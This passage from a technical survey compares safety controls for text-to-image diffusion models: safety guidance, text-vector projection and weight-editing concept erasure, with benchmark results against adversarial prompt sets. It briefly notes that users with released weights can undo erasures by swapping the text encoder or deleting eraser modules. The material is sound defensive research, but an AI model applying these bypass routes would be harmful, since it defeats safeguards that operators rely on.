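so it is a running average of past safety terms, and a larger $\beta_m$ makes it change more slowly. It accumulates during the warm-up as well, which means that a picture with a lot to remove gets a stronger correction as soon as the warm-up ends. If a number receives the same push $g$ at every step, the safety term approaches $g/(1-s_m)$. With $s_m = 0.5$ the push eventually doubles. Schramowski and colleagues saw visible artifacts when they set $s_m$ higher than that.

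### The unsafe text and the four settings

The default unsafe text is a single list of 20 terms. Schramowski and colleagues based it on the content policies of services such as DALL-E. Four terms concern sex and the body (sexual, nudity, bodily fluids, obscene gestures), and four concern crime (illegal activity, theft, drug use, vandalism). The others cover violence and injury, suicide, hatred, harassment and the abuse of children. An operator can add or delete terms without retraining the model.

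They propose four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 steps | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Medium | 10 steps | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 steps | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 steps | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the paper's examples, the Weak setting removed superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it suppressed nudity in plainly pornographic pictures but not always in oil paintings. The Medium setting tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, while Strong and Max produced something closer to a dress.

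Max lies outside the ranges that Schramowski and colleagues recommend for general use (a threshold of at most 0.03, a scale of at most 3,000 and at least five warm-up steps). It also disables most of what distinguishes SLD. Two predictions for the same latent rarely differ by as much as 1.0 in any one value, so nearly every value passes the threshold, and $\mu$ reaches 1 at a difference of 0.0002. Apart from momentum, the rule is then the same as the anchored negative prompt in TraSCE. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that Max often changed images about as much as a negative prompt did.

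SLD needs one more network pass per step than a negative prompt. In the supplement to *When Safety Collides*, SLD took 4.0 seconds per image on an H100 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 steps, but the supplement gives no time for the unprotected model for comparison. Choi and colleagues timed other methods that add a third pass, on a slower GPU. These took about 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 3.2 for both the unprotected model and a negative prompt. An operator can therefore expect SLD to take roughly 50% longer per image than either.

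### SLD against a negative prompt on I2P

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or NudeNet detected exposed genitalia. They used the same 20-term list for SLD and for the negative prompt, so the comparison isolates the sampling rule. The image-quality column gives FID on COCO captions.

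| Control | All categories | Sexual | Violence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 35% | 43% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 12% | 24% | not measured |
| SLD Weak | 29% | 23% | 36% | 15.81 |
| SLD Medium | 19% | 14% | 23% | 16.90 |
| SLD Strong | 13% | 9% | 17% | 18.28 |
| SLD Max | 9% | 6% | 14% | 18.76 |

They conclude that negative prompting reduces inappropriate content less than SLD does, but their results support this only for SLD's Strong and Max settings. Negative prompting did far better than Weak and about as well as Medium, with one fewer model pass per denoising step.

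Detector errors also make the lowest rates in the table hard to interpret. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifier's false positive rate is about equal to the rate they measured for Max. If so, most of the images flagged under Max were harmless, and the experiment cannot show how much unsafe content remained.

The method keeps failing on some prompts, which averages hide. If a user generates ten images for each of 25 I2P prompts, on average 96% of the images in the worst batch of ten are inappropriate without protection, 72% under Strong and 60% under Max. This figure was not computed for the negative prompt.

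Safe Latent Diffusion also claims that a negative prompt always produces images significantly different from the original. It supports this with example pictures, but its quality measurements do not include a negative prompt. SLD's Weak and Medium settings plausibly change images less, since their warm-up of 10 or 15 steps before guidance begins is designed to protect the composition. If so, the best argument for SLD is Medium, which removed as much as the negative prompt and may have changed the picture less. However, Choi and colleagues later computed FID against the unprotected model's own images, so that a lower value means less change, and found 51.74 for a negative prompt that named only nudity and 57.09 for SLD Medium.

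In a study on DrawBench, a collection of test prompts, people compared SLD's images with the originals and rated SLD's as equal or better in quality in 62% to 64% of judgements, depending on the setting. Schramowski and colleagues interpreted this as a slight preference for SLD. But the percentage includes ties, and the remaining judgements, a little over a third, favoured the original.

"Safe Latent Diffusion" also tests whether SLD corrects the model's bias in how often it generates nudity for different countries. The test used 100 images for each of 50 countries, with the country's name followed by "body" as the prompt. Without SLD, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity on average, and over 75% did for Japan. SLD's Strong setting reduced the average to 9.25% and Japan's share to 12.0%. The countries' rankings before and after still had a correlation of 0.52, so the bias shrank but did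 not disappear.

SLD depends on the model having learned unsafe content, because it derives the unsafe direction from the model's own predictions. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all unsafe material from training data. Their test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, partly reduces this concern. SLD Max still reduced inappropriate images from 40% to 10%, about the same as on version 1.4, and to 5% for sexual prompts. The text encoder of version 2.0 had not gone through the same filtering.

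### Editing the text vectors: SAFREE

*SAFREE* (2024) moves the main intervention from the noise predictions to the text vectors that the network receives. The text encoder converts a list of unsafe phrases into vectors, and these vectors span a subspace, meaning all the directions that one can make by combining them. If the columns of a matrix $C$ are the vectors of the unsafe phrases, the standard formula for projecting onto their subspace is $P = C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$. For a prompt vector $p$, the part outside the subspace is

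$$p^{\perp} = (I - P)\,p .$$

For example, if the unsafe subspace is the first axis of a plane and a prompt vector is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the edited vector is $(0,\,0.8)$, so the network never receives the removed component. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that SAFREE first measures how closely the prompt relates to the unsafe phrases and edits the vectors only if the relation is strong. This "adaptive" step should leave most harmless prompts unchanged. SAFREE also filters the picture's internal features during sampling, and Choi and colleagues attribute its extra computation to this filtering. In their timing, SAFREE took 4.67 seconds per image, close to the time needed with a third network pass.

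The projection avoids guidance collapse. A prompt that repeats the unsafe text disables a negative prompt, but the projection removes it completely because it lies entirely inside the subspace. However, the projection acts on words. Many I2P prompts look innocent and still produce nudity, and their vectors may not have a large component in the subspace of words such as "nudity". Choi and colleagues object that methods of this kind ignore the evidence that accumulates in the image during sampling.

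SAFREE transfers easily to other models because it needs access only to the text vectors and some internal features. It reduced unsafe outputs by 48% on Stable Diffusion XL and by 47% on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different network design. It also achieved large reductions on two video generators, ZeroScopeT2V and CogVideoX-5B.

### Merging several harms into one direction

SLD's default list and SAFREE's subspace both combine many kinds of harm, on the assumption that a longer list protects against more. To test this, Xiang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SLD or SAFREE on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, changing only which of SLD's seven categories of terms they gave the method. The table gives the share of images judged harmful, by NudeNet for the sexual prompts and by Q16 for the violent ones.

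| Terms given to the control | SLD, sexual prompts | SLD, violent prompts | SAFREE, sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 67.2% | 52.8% | 67.2% |
| Sexual only | 3.2% | 26.4% | 32.6% |
| Violence only | 59.4% | 6.2% | 68.8% |
| Hate only | 72.4% | 34.6% | 72.6% |
| Hate and sexual | 5.8% | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | 63.0% |

SLD nearly eliminated nudity when given only the sexual terms, but it failed on almost half the prompts when given the full list. SAFREE with the full list hardly differed from no control. Steering away from hate produced slightly more nudity than no steering.

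Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss to safety directions that cancel each other. They computed a separate direction for each category and found that some point in nearly opposite ways, and that their relations change from one sampling step to the next. They then measured how much of each category's direction remains in the merged one by projecting the merged direction onto it and dividing by the merged direction's length. On sexual prompts, the sexual direction had a notably low share. Cancellation is consistent with the results, but they don't establish it as the cause. Because the merged list is encoded as one text, the network may also respond less to "nudity" when 19 other terms accompany it, even if no directions oppose each other.

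The effect appeared with more than one list and model, though its size varied a lot. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports that, with a list of 42 finer-grained terms, 25.8% of sexual prompts still produced harmful images when the list was merged, compared with 2.8% when it was restricted to sexual terms. On Stable Diffusion 3 with SLD's default terms, the rates were 18.2% and 7.8%. The gap was smaller for violent prompts, at 13.6% against 6.2%.

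The repair, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance, chooses one category at every step:

1. The network predicts the noise for each category's terms, as well as for the user's prompt and the empty prompt.
2. The sampler subtracts the empty prediction from each of the others, which gives one direction per category and one for the prompt.
3. It picks the category whose direction makes the smallest angle with the prompt's direction.
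4. It applies SLD with that category alone.

For SAFREE, the method picks the category whose removal leaves the shortest prompt vector, since that category accounts for most of the prompt.

Xiang and colleagues tested the repair on 3,443 harmful prompts from T2VSafetyBench, where it reduced SLD's harmful rate from 25.2% to 9.8%. On I2P the rate fell less, from 12.7% to 10.2%. FID on harmless captions barely changed (52.11 and 52.00). A simpler alternative is to have a language model classify the prompt once, before sampling. With GPT-4o as the classifier, SLD's harmful rate fell to 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench but rose from 15.7% to 20.1% on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to misclassified prompts and to the category staying fixed while the image changes.

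Choosing a category at every step takes one more network pass for each category. With seven categories, the time per image rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds, while for SAFREE, which compares only text vectors, it rose from 3.9 to 3.98. An operator who cares about a single harm can avoid the problem by listing only the terms for that harm. The difference in texts alone could also determine the result of a comparison between SLD with its default list and a negative prompt that names only nudity.

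### Setting the strength from the evolving image

SLD decides number by number whether to push, but it never estimates whether the unsafe concept is actually appearing in the picture. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) derives the strength from such an estimate. The aim is to sample from the distribution of pictures for the prompt $c$, with each picture weighted by the probability that it does not contain the unwanted concept $n$. Written with noise predictions, the rule becomes

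$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \lambda_0\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,n) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\bigr),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability, given the current latent, that the picture will contain the concept, and $\lambda_0$ is an overall strength. The fraction is the odds of the concept. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 0.11, so a harmless picture hardly changes. At 0.5 it is 1, and at 0.99 it is 99.

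The model does not output the probability $p_t$, so the sampler has to track it. Each sampling step moves the latent to a new point, and the model's predictions with and without the unwanted concept each give an expected position for that point. If the new point lies closer to the position predicted with the concept, $p_t$ rises, and otherwise it falls. The move depends on the guidance strength, which in turn depends on $p_t$ after the move, so the method uses $p_t$ from the previous step instead. This approximation becomes exact as the number of steps approaches infinity.

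*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) states that the scheme is exact only when the noise predictions are perfect, the number of steps goes to infinity, and the strength $\lambda_0$ equals 1. With a higher strength, the guided predictions no longer correspond to any process of adding noise to real pictures, so the sampler is no longer guaranteed to draw from the intended distribution. A real run with 50 steps and a learned network meets at most the condition on $\lambda_0$, so the guarantee motivates the rule more than it describes its results.

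Choi and colleagues had difficulty applying the method to text prompts. In a fixed set of classes, "not a dog" means one of the other classes, but "not nudity" has no such definite meaning. The estimated probability seldom came near 1, which left the push close to zero. To strengthen the push, they added a temperature parameter. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the success rate of the P4D attack prompts from 51.7% to 12.6%, but the higher temperatures saturated or blurred harmless pictures. The odds also grow very fast near a probability of 1, so small errors produce huge pushes. Capping the odds at 50 improved the pictures but raised the success rate of the MMA-Diffusion prompts from 13.9% to 39.1%. These results come from their own version of the method, which estimates the joint prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,n)$ differently because the original estimate brought little benefit in their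 tests.

Their alternative, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), replaces the probability with a score for concept presence. For one step, up to a weight, the score is

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)\rVert^2 .$$

The score is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the empty one and close to the negative one. In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of negative prompts, the empty prediction is at $(0,0)$ and the negative one is at $(1,0)$. The prompt for a nude person on a beach, at $(1,1)$, scores $2 - 1 = 1$. The adversarial prompt at $(1,\,0.1)$ and a copy of the negative prompt also score 1, while the harmless beach prompt at $(0,1)$ scores $1 - 2 = -1$. The score therefore separates the cases that the standard negative prompt fails to distinguish. The small gap between the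 prompt's prediction and the negative one, which causes guidance collapse, also raises the score.

The full score has two parts. The first averages the scores of the steps already taken, using the predictions that the sampler applied. The second, weighted by $k$, is based on the finished picture that the sampler would get by removing all the predicted noise at once. The second part matters, since reducing $k$ from 16 to 2 (and the threshold in proportion) raised the success rate of P4D prompts from 2.6% to 12.6%.

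CRG does nothing while the score $S$ stays at or below a threshold $\tau$. Above it, CRG makes the smallest change to the prediction that brings the score back to the threshold, multiplied by a safety margin $\lambda_0$:

$$\epsilon^{*} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \lambda_0\,\frac{S-\tau}{k\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing).$$

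The push grows in proportion to the excess and, unlike a push based on odds, does not grow without bound as the probability nears 1. Suppose that in the example $\tau = 0$, $k = 2$ and there are no earlier steps. The nude beach prompt then moves from $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,\,1)$ without the margin, and to $(0.1,\,1)$ with the margin of 1.8 that Choi and colleagues use for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The harmless beach prompt does not change.

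On that model, CRG let through 2.6% of P4D prompts, 5.9% of UnlearnDiffAtk prompts and 16.4% of MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 33.8%, 18.3% and 45.3% for a fixed negative prompt. CRG also changed harmless images less, with an FID against the unprotected model's images of 36.05, compared with 51.74 for the negative prompt. Dynamic negative guidance did slightly better than CRG on MMA-Diffusion (13.9%) and worse on the other two. CRG takes 4.80 seconds per image, about 50% longer than a negative prompt.

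The threshold is still a compromise between safety and image quality. Lowering it from 45 to 0 reduced the success of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 21.4% to 7.9% but raised FID from 31.16 to 52.05, about the level of the fixed negative prompt. The right values also differ between models, so an operator who changes models has to tune the method again. The threshold is 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 75 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0 for Stable Diffusion 3, where $k$ rises from 16 to 1,024. The attack prompts came from existing collections and were not optimised against CRG. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the method may get past it, and that the score measures only the concept the operator has put into words.

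CRG can handle several harms without merging them into one text. Choi and colleagues scored nudity and violence separately and applied the corrections one after the other. Protection against violence improved slightly over the violence-only version, but 4.6% of P4D prompts succeeded, up from 2.6% with the nudity-only version. This loss of protection is far smaller than the one Xiang and colleagues measured for merged lists, although the two experiments used different prompts and this one covered only two harms. The second harm requires another network pass, which raised the time per image to 6.42 seconds, twice that of a plain negative prompt.

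## Changing the model's weights to erase a concept

Negative prompts and safety guidance recompute their correction for every image. Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses the same kind of correction as a training target, so a short fine-tuning run stores it in the weights.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD starts from a description of the pictures that the edited model should produce. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $c$ for the concept, the aim is

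$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

The more likely a picture is to show the concept, the more its probability falls relative to other pictures, and the strength $\eta$ controls how steeply. Bayes' rule expresses $P(c \mid x)$ through the model's distributions with and without the prompt, and taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction. Noise predictions correspond to such gradients, so the aim becomes a target for the edited model's prediction:

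$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing).$$

The target is the empty prediction minus a multiple of the concept direction $\Delta$. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model in training partly denoises a latent, with the concept's name as the prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the concept's name and once with the empty prompt.
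3. The training program combines the two predictions into the target and adjusts the weights so that the edited model's prediction for the concept's name moves towards it.

The operator supplies only the name of the concept, because the model generates its own training latents.

To see what the edit does during sampling, suppose that training reaches the target exactly and leaves the empty prediction unchanged. When a user types the concept's name, CFG returns

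$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,(-\eta\,\Delta) = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing) - s\,\eta\,\Delta .$$

The table compares this with the inference-time controls when the operator's text is the same as the user's. The last column uses the earlier two-number example, where the empty prediction is $(0,0)$ and the concept prediction is $(1,0)$.

| Control, at a guidance scale of 7.5 | Result when the user types the concept's name | Example |
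|---|---|---|
| None, or SLD without momentum | Empty prediction $+\,7.5\,\Delta$ | (7.5, 0) |
| Standard negative prompt | Empty prediction $+\,\Delta$ | (1, 0) |
| Negative prompt anchored at the empty prediction | Empty prediction | (0, 0) |
| ESD with $\eta = 1$ | Empty prediction $-\,7.5\,\Delta$ | (−7.5, 0) |

ESD gives the same result as the anchored negative prompt would if the user had typed nothing. ESD therefore trains negative guidance into the weights, and guidance collapse cannot occur for the concept's own name. The edit also works at a guidance scale of 1, where a negative prompt has no effect, and it leaves the user free to use the negative prompt for something else.

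However, the training objective sets a target only for the prompt used in training. The result for another prompt, such as "a nude person on a beach", depends on how far the change in the weights spreads. A negative prompt acts on every request, but a weight edit acts only where the training generalises, so it can miss a paraphrase and can also damage an unrelated subject.

Gandikota and colleagues tested this spread with the Eiffel Tower. They trained five models to erase descriptions that never name it, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted the models for the Eiffel Tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images and the edited models in 38 on average, so erasing a description roughly halved how often the name produced the tower.

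### Which layers to train

Part of this spread depends on the choice of layers. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, which take in the prompt, and ESD-u fine-tunes only the other layers. When the target was Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed parts of that style from images in other artists' styles, while ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, since prompts often do not mention it. At $\eta = 3$, their classifiers flagged 23% of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u.

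The strength $\eta$ works much like a guidance scale and involves a similar trade-off. To measure this trade-off, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* used ESD-u to erase nudity at three strengths, then ran an image classifier on each model's images of ordinary objects.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Fall in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

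Increasing the strength from 1 to 10 reduced nudity by nine more points and made the damage to objects about five times larger. When erasing a whole object class, ESD sometimes removed only a typical feature. Erasing "church" removed the crosses from the pictures, but the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of them.

### Replacing the concept with an anchor

ESD defines what the model should move away from but does not specify what it should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concept Ablation at about the same time. This method overwrites the target with an anchor, a broader or similar concept that the model draws instead. For example, "Grumpy Cat", a famous internet cat, becomes "cat", and "Van Gogh" becomes an ordinary painting.

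The training data come from the model itself. A language model writes 200 prompts containing the anchor, such as "photo of a cat", and the original diffusion model draws 1,000 pictures from them. The training program then changes "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt and minimises the distance between two noise predictions for the same noisy picture:

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,a) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) \rVert ,$$

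where $a$ is the anchor prompt and $c$ the target prompt. It treats the anchor's prediction as fixed, so the gradient pulls the target towards the anchor. A second loss trains the model on ordinary anchor pictures with their own prompts. Without it, the edit could damage the word "cat", since that word is part of "Grumpy Cat".

After a perfect edit, classifier-free guidance (CFG) gives the same result for "Grumpy Cat" as for "cat", so a user who asks for Grumpy Cat gets a random cat at the full guidance scale. This keeps the output among images the original model draws well, whereas ESD's target moves the prediction to a point that may not correspond to any natural image.

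Kumari and colleagues also tried training on mismatched pairs, such as the prompt "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of another cat. This worked, but converged more slowly and did worse on some characters, such as Nemo. When they instead raised the model's error on Grumpy Cat pictures, it gradually began to produce noise, and similar concepts were damaged too.

Changing only the text embedding erased a concept about as well as changing the cross-attention weights, but small misspellings such as "Van Gough" and "Nemoo" brought the concept back. Cross-attention edits withstood these misspellings but did slightly worse on neighbouring concepts. Changing all the weights of the noise-predicting network worked best for images the model had memorised from its training data, reducing the share of near-copies across eight prompts from 60.1% to 0.3%.

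Erasing a concept by name can leave the same content available through other prompts. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, and they had to erase that phrase separately. Training on pictures of the target instead of the anchor removed famous paintings but performed worse on characters and individual animals.

### Editing cross-attention by formula

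For cross-attention, a formula can compute the new weights at once, because each layer simply multiplies a token's text vector by a key matrix and a value matrix. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, call their version UCE. It takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit, each with a text vector $c_i$ and a replacement $a_i$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. If $W_0$ is the original matrix, the new one minimises

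$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 a_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2 .$$

The first sum maps each erased concept to the output of its replacement, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} W_0 a_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} W_0 c_j c_j^{T}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

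The replacement for an artist can be "art". For nudity, it is the empty prompt, so the edited word has about the same effect as leaving the word out.

An example shows how such an edit can go wrong. Suppose text vectors have two numbers and the original matrix leaves every vector unchanged. The operator erases an artist at $(1,0)$ by mapping it to "art" at $(0,1)$, and preserves another artist at $(1,1)$. The third column gives the outputs after this edit, and the fourth gives the outputs after an edit that also preserves "art".

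| Text vector | Original output | One concept preserved | "Art" preserved as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased artist (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| Preserved artist (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| "Art" (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.33, 0.67) |

The first edit satisfies both constraints exactly, but "art" now produces the erased artist's output. Adding "art" to the preserved set creates three constraints, which a matrix of this size cannot satisfy at once. The formula gives an approximate solution that leaves the erasure incomplete and shifts both preserved concepts.

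Real text vectors contain hundreds of numbers, so an edit can satisfy far more demands before they conflict. UCE's tests show the limit. The experimenters took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some from the model, preserved the rest, and then generated pictures for everyday COCO captions. They compared the edited model's pictures with the original model's using LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical ones.

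| Artists erased | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | – | 31.32 |
| 1 | 14.37 | 0.05 | 31.35 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 0.22 | 31.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 0.30 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 0.44 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 0.47 | 16.79 |

Image quality collapsed somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists. Individual pictures changed much earlier. After 50 erasures, LPIPS had already reached 0.22, though FID had hardly moved. Kim and Qi describe a later method, EMCID, which combines a formula with a training stage and scales to more than 1,000 simultaneous edits.

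In the example, an attacker might recover the concept after the first edit by using the vector $(0,1)$, which reproduces the erased artist's original output. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces RECE, a method that finds and erases such vectors. After a UCE-style edit, RECE derives a text vector that makes the edited model produce the concept again, erases that vector too, and repeats. An extra term in the derivation limits the effect on unrelated concepts. Without it, the derivation could return a vector like that of "art", and erasing that vector would do more harm than good. Both steps have closed-form solutions, and the whole edit takes about three seconds. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses three rounds of RECE in its comparison.

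MACE and SalUn are two other weight-editing methods that often appear in comparisons. MACE trains a small adapter for each concept and merges the adapters with a formula, so it can erase up to 100 concepts at once. SalUn uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for a concept and focuses the fine-tuning on them.

### Training against adversarial prompts

RECE searches for attacks on a few matrices. Adversarial training applies the same idea to fine-tuning, by looking for a prompt that defeats the current model and training the model against it. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed AdvUnlearn, which does this with two linked optimisations.

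The inner one changes a limited number of tokens in the concept's prompt to find an adversarial prompt $c'$ that minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c) \rVert^2 ,$$

that is, a prompt for which the edited model predicts what the original model predicted for the forbidden concept. The outer optimisation applies the ESD loss to $c'$ instead of the concept's name. The two alternate, so that every change to the weights is followed by a new attack.

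Applying this training directly made ordinary images worse. It cut the success rate of the UnlearnDiffAtk attack from 73.24% for plain ESD to 43.48%, but raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48, compared with 16.7 for the unmodified model. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a separate set of harmless prompts. They also trained the text encoder instead of the noise-predicting network, which they found gave a better balance between robustness and image quality.

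*Receler* (2023) trains its defence against attacks that are learned vectors instead of words. It attaches the vectors to the embedding of the erased concept and adjusts them until the protected model's prediction matches the original's. It then holds the vectors fixed, trains the defence, and repeats both steps. The defence consists of small extra modules, called erasers, after each cross-attention layer. Each eraser has two linear layers with an activation function between them. A regularisation term uses attention maps to confine the erasers' effect to the part of the picture that contains the concept.

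Both designs resist adversarial prompts, but if a developer releases the weights, someone who can edit the files can undo the erasure about as easily as removing a filter. Stable Diffusion 1's text encoder is a public CLIP model, so a user could replace AdvUnlearn's version with the original. A user could also delete Receler's erasers, since the original layers remain underneath.

Weight-editing methods differ widely in the time and memory they need. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) measured the time to erase one concept on an A100. UCE took about 4 seconds, ESD 53 minutes, Receler 59 minutes and AdvUnlearn 66 minutes. AdvUnlearn also needed 29 GB of memory, about five times as much as UCE.

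Editing a model's weights adds little or no time to generating each picture, unlike safety guidance. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reproduces timings in which MACE took 535 seconds to prepare and train a model that erases ten concepts, and then 0.9 seconds per picture, compared with 1.4 for SLD. At those rates, MACE takes less total time than SLD after about 1,070 pictures, but it never takes less than a negative prompt, which adds no time.

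### Damage to related concepts

To measure the damage that an edit causes close to the erased concept, Amara and colleagues built EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts. They used language models and the ImageNet hierarchy to collect candidates, and people checked that the original model could draw them. Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. The benchmark covers four relations between an erased concept and its neighbours:

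- visually similar objects, such as a cat and a tiger;
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne;
- members of a broader category, such as a goldfish and a guppy;
- things that people usually mention together, such as the sun and the moon.

The table gives results for five weight-modifying methods applied to Stable Diffusion, with CLIP used to test whether each picture showed the requested concept. The results are averages over ten objects, except in the last column, which averages over 15 artists. Lower is better in the second and third columns, and higher is better in the last two.

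| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |

All the methods except UCE lost about 20 points on similar objects. UCE lost only about two, but CLIP still recognised the erased object in four out of ten images. Receler, the most thorough at removing objects and their synonyms, reduced accuracy on similar artists to a third of its original value. Stronger erasure did not always do more damage, since AdvUnlearn removed far more of the target than ESD but harmed similar objects almost equally.

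Results vary widely between individual words, which the averages don't show. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", CLIP recognised a cat in 19% of the pictures for "cat" but a kitten in 87% of those for "kitten". Receler reduced "kitten" to 2%, but it also reduced "tiger" from 100% to 27% and "lynx" from 94% to 12%. Hot-air balloons and houses stayed at 100% for every method. The damage was concentrated on concepts close to the target, so a model can score well on general captions and still have lost most of its ability to draw related animals.

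The original ESD paper had already found a wider effect. Across ten models, each with one object class erased, average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn reduced accuracy on the others from 75.8% to 49.4%, even though most of them, such as churches and golf balls, have little in common with a horn.

UCE can also make pictures look worse, despite its high accuracy in producing the correct objects. On a learned measure of visible distortion, where higher means fewer flaws, pictures of concepts related to "cat" scored 87.7 before erasure and 72.4 after UCE, about the same as after MACE and AdvUnlearn. In a study with 11 participants and 50 pairs of pictures, people preferred the original model to UCE for quality and freedom from distortion, but were closer to neutral on how well the pictures matched the text.

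Amara and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by specifying which concepts the methods should preserve. When they erased "cat" and added similar animals such as the tiger and the panther to the preserved set one by one, pictures of those animals improved but were still distorted. The more similar animals they added, the more of the cat came back. The same thing happens in the two-number example above, because preserving close neighbours conflicts with removing the target. Adding unrelated concepts, such as a house or a boat, did not help.

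Erasing a concept together with its synonyms worked better than erasing it alone or with unrelated concepts. The average distortion score for similar objects was 78.3 with synonyms, 71.9 for a single concept, and 71.4 with unrelated concepts.

EraseBench shows that weight edits damage related concepts, but it does not test negative prompts or safety guidance, so its results don't establish whether weight edits do more damage than these simpler controls. A negative prompt of "cat" would presumably harm tigers too, since the model's predictions for the two are similar. Amara and colleagues also used an empty prompt as the anchor for every method that needs one. Separate trials with more specific anchors, such as Post-Impressionism for Van Gogh, did not consistently improve results on related concepts.

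### Adding guidance to an edited model

An operator who has already edited the weights could add safety guidance as a second safeguard. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this combination on DUO, a fine-tuning method that uses pairs of unsafe and safe pictures to train the model to favour the safe ones. Raising DUO's $\beta$ setting preserves more of the original model's behaviour but weakens erasure. They added SLD's Medium setting or SAFREE, with a list of 17 sexual terms, and ran 95 Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. They measured the defence success rate, which is the share of prompts for which NudeNet found no nudity.

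| $\beta$ | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD, learned embedding | With SAFREE, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| 500 | 93% | 94% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 72% | 68% | 99% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 44% | 48% | 57% | 94% | 95% |

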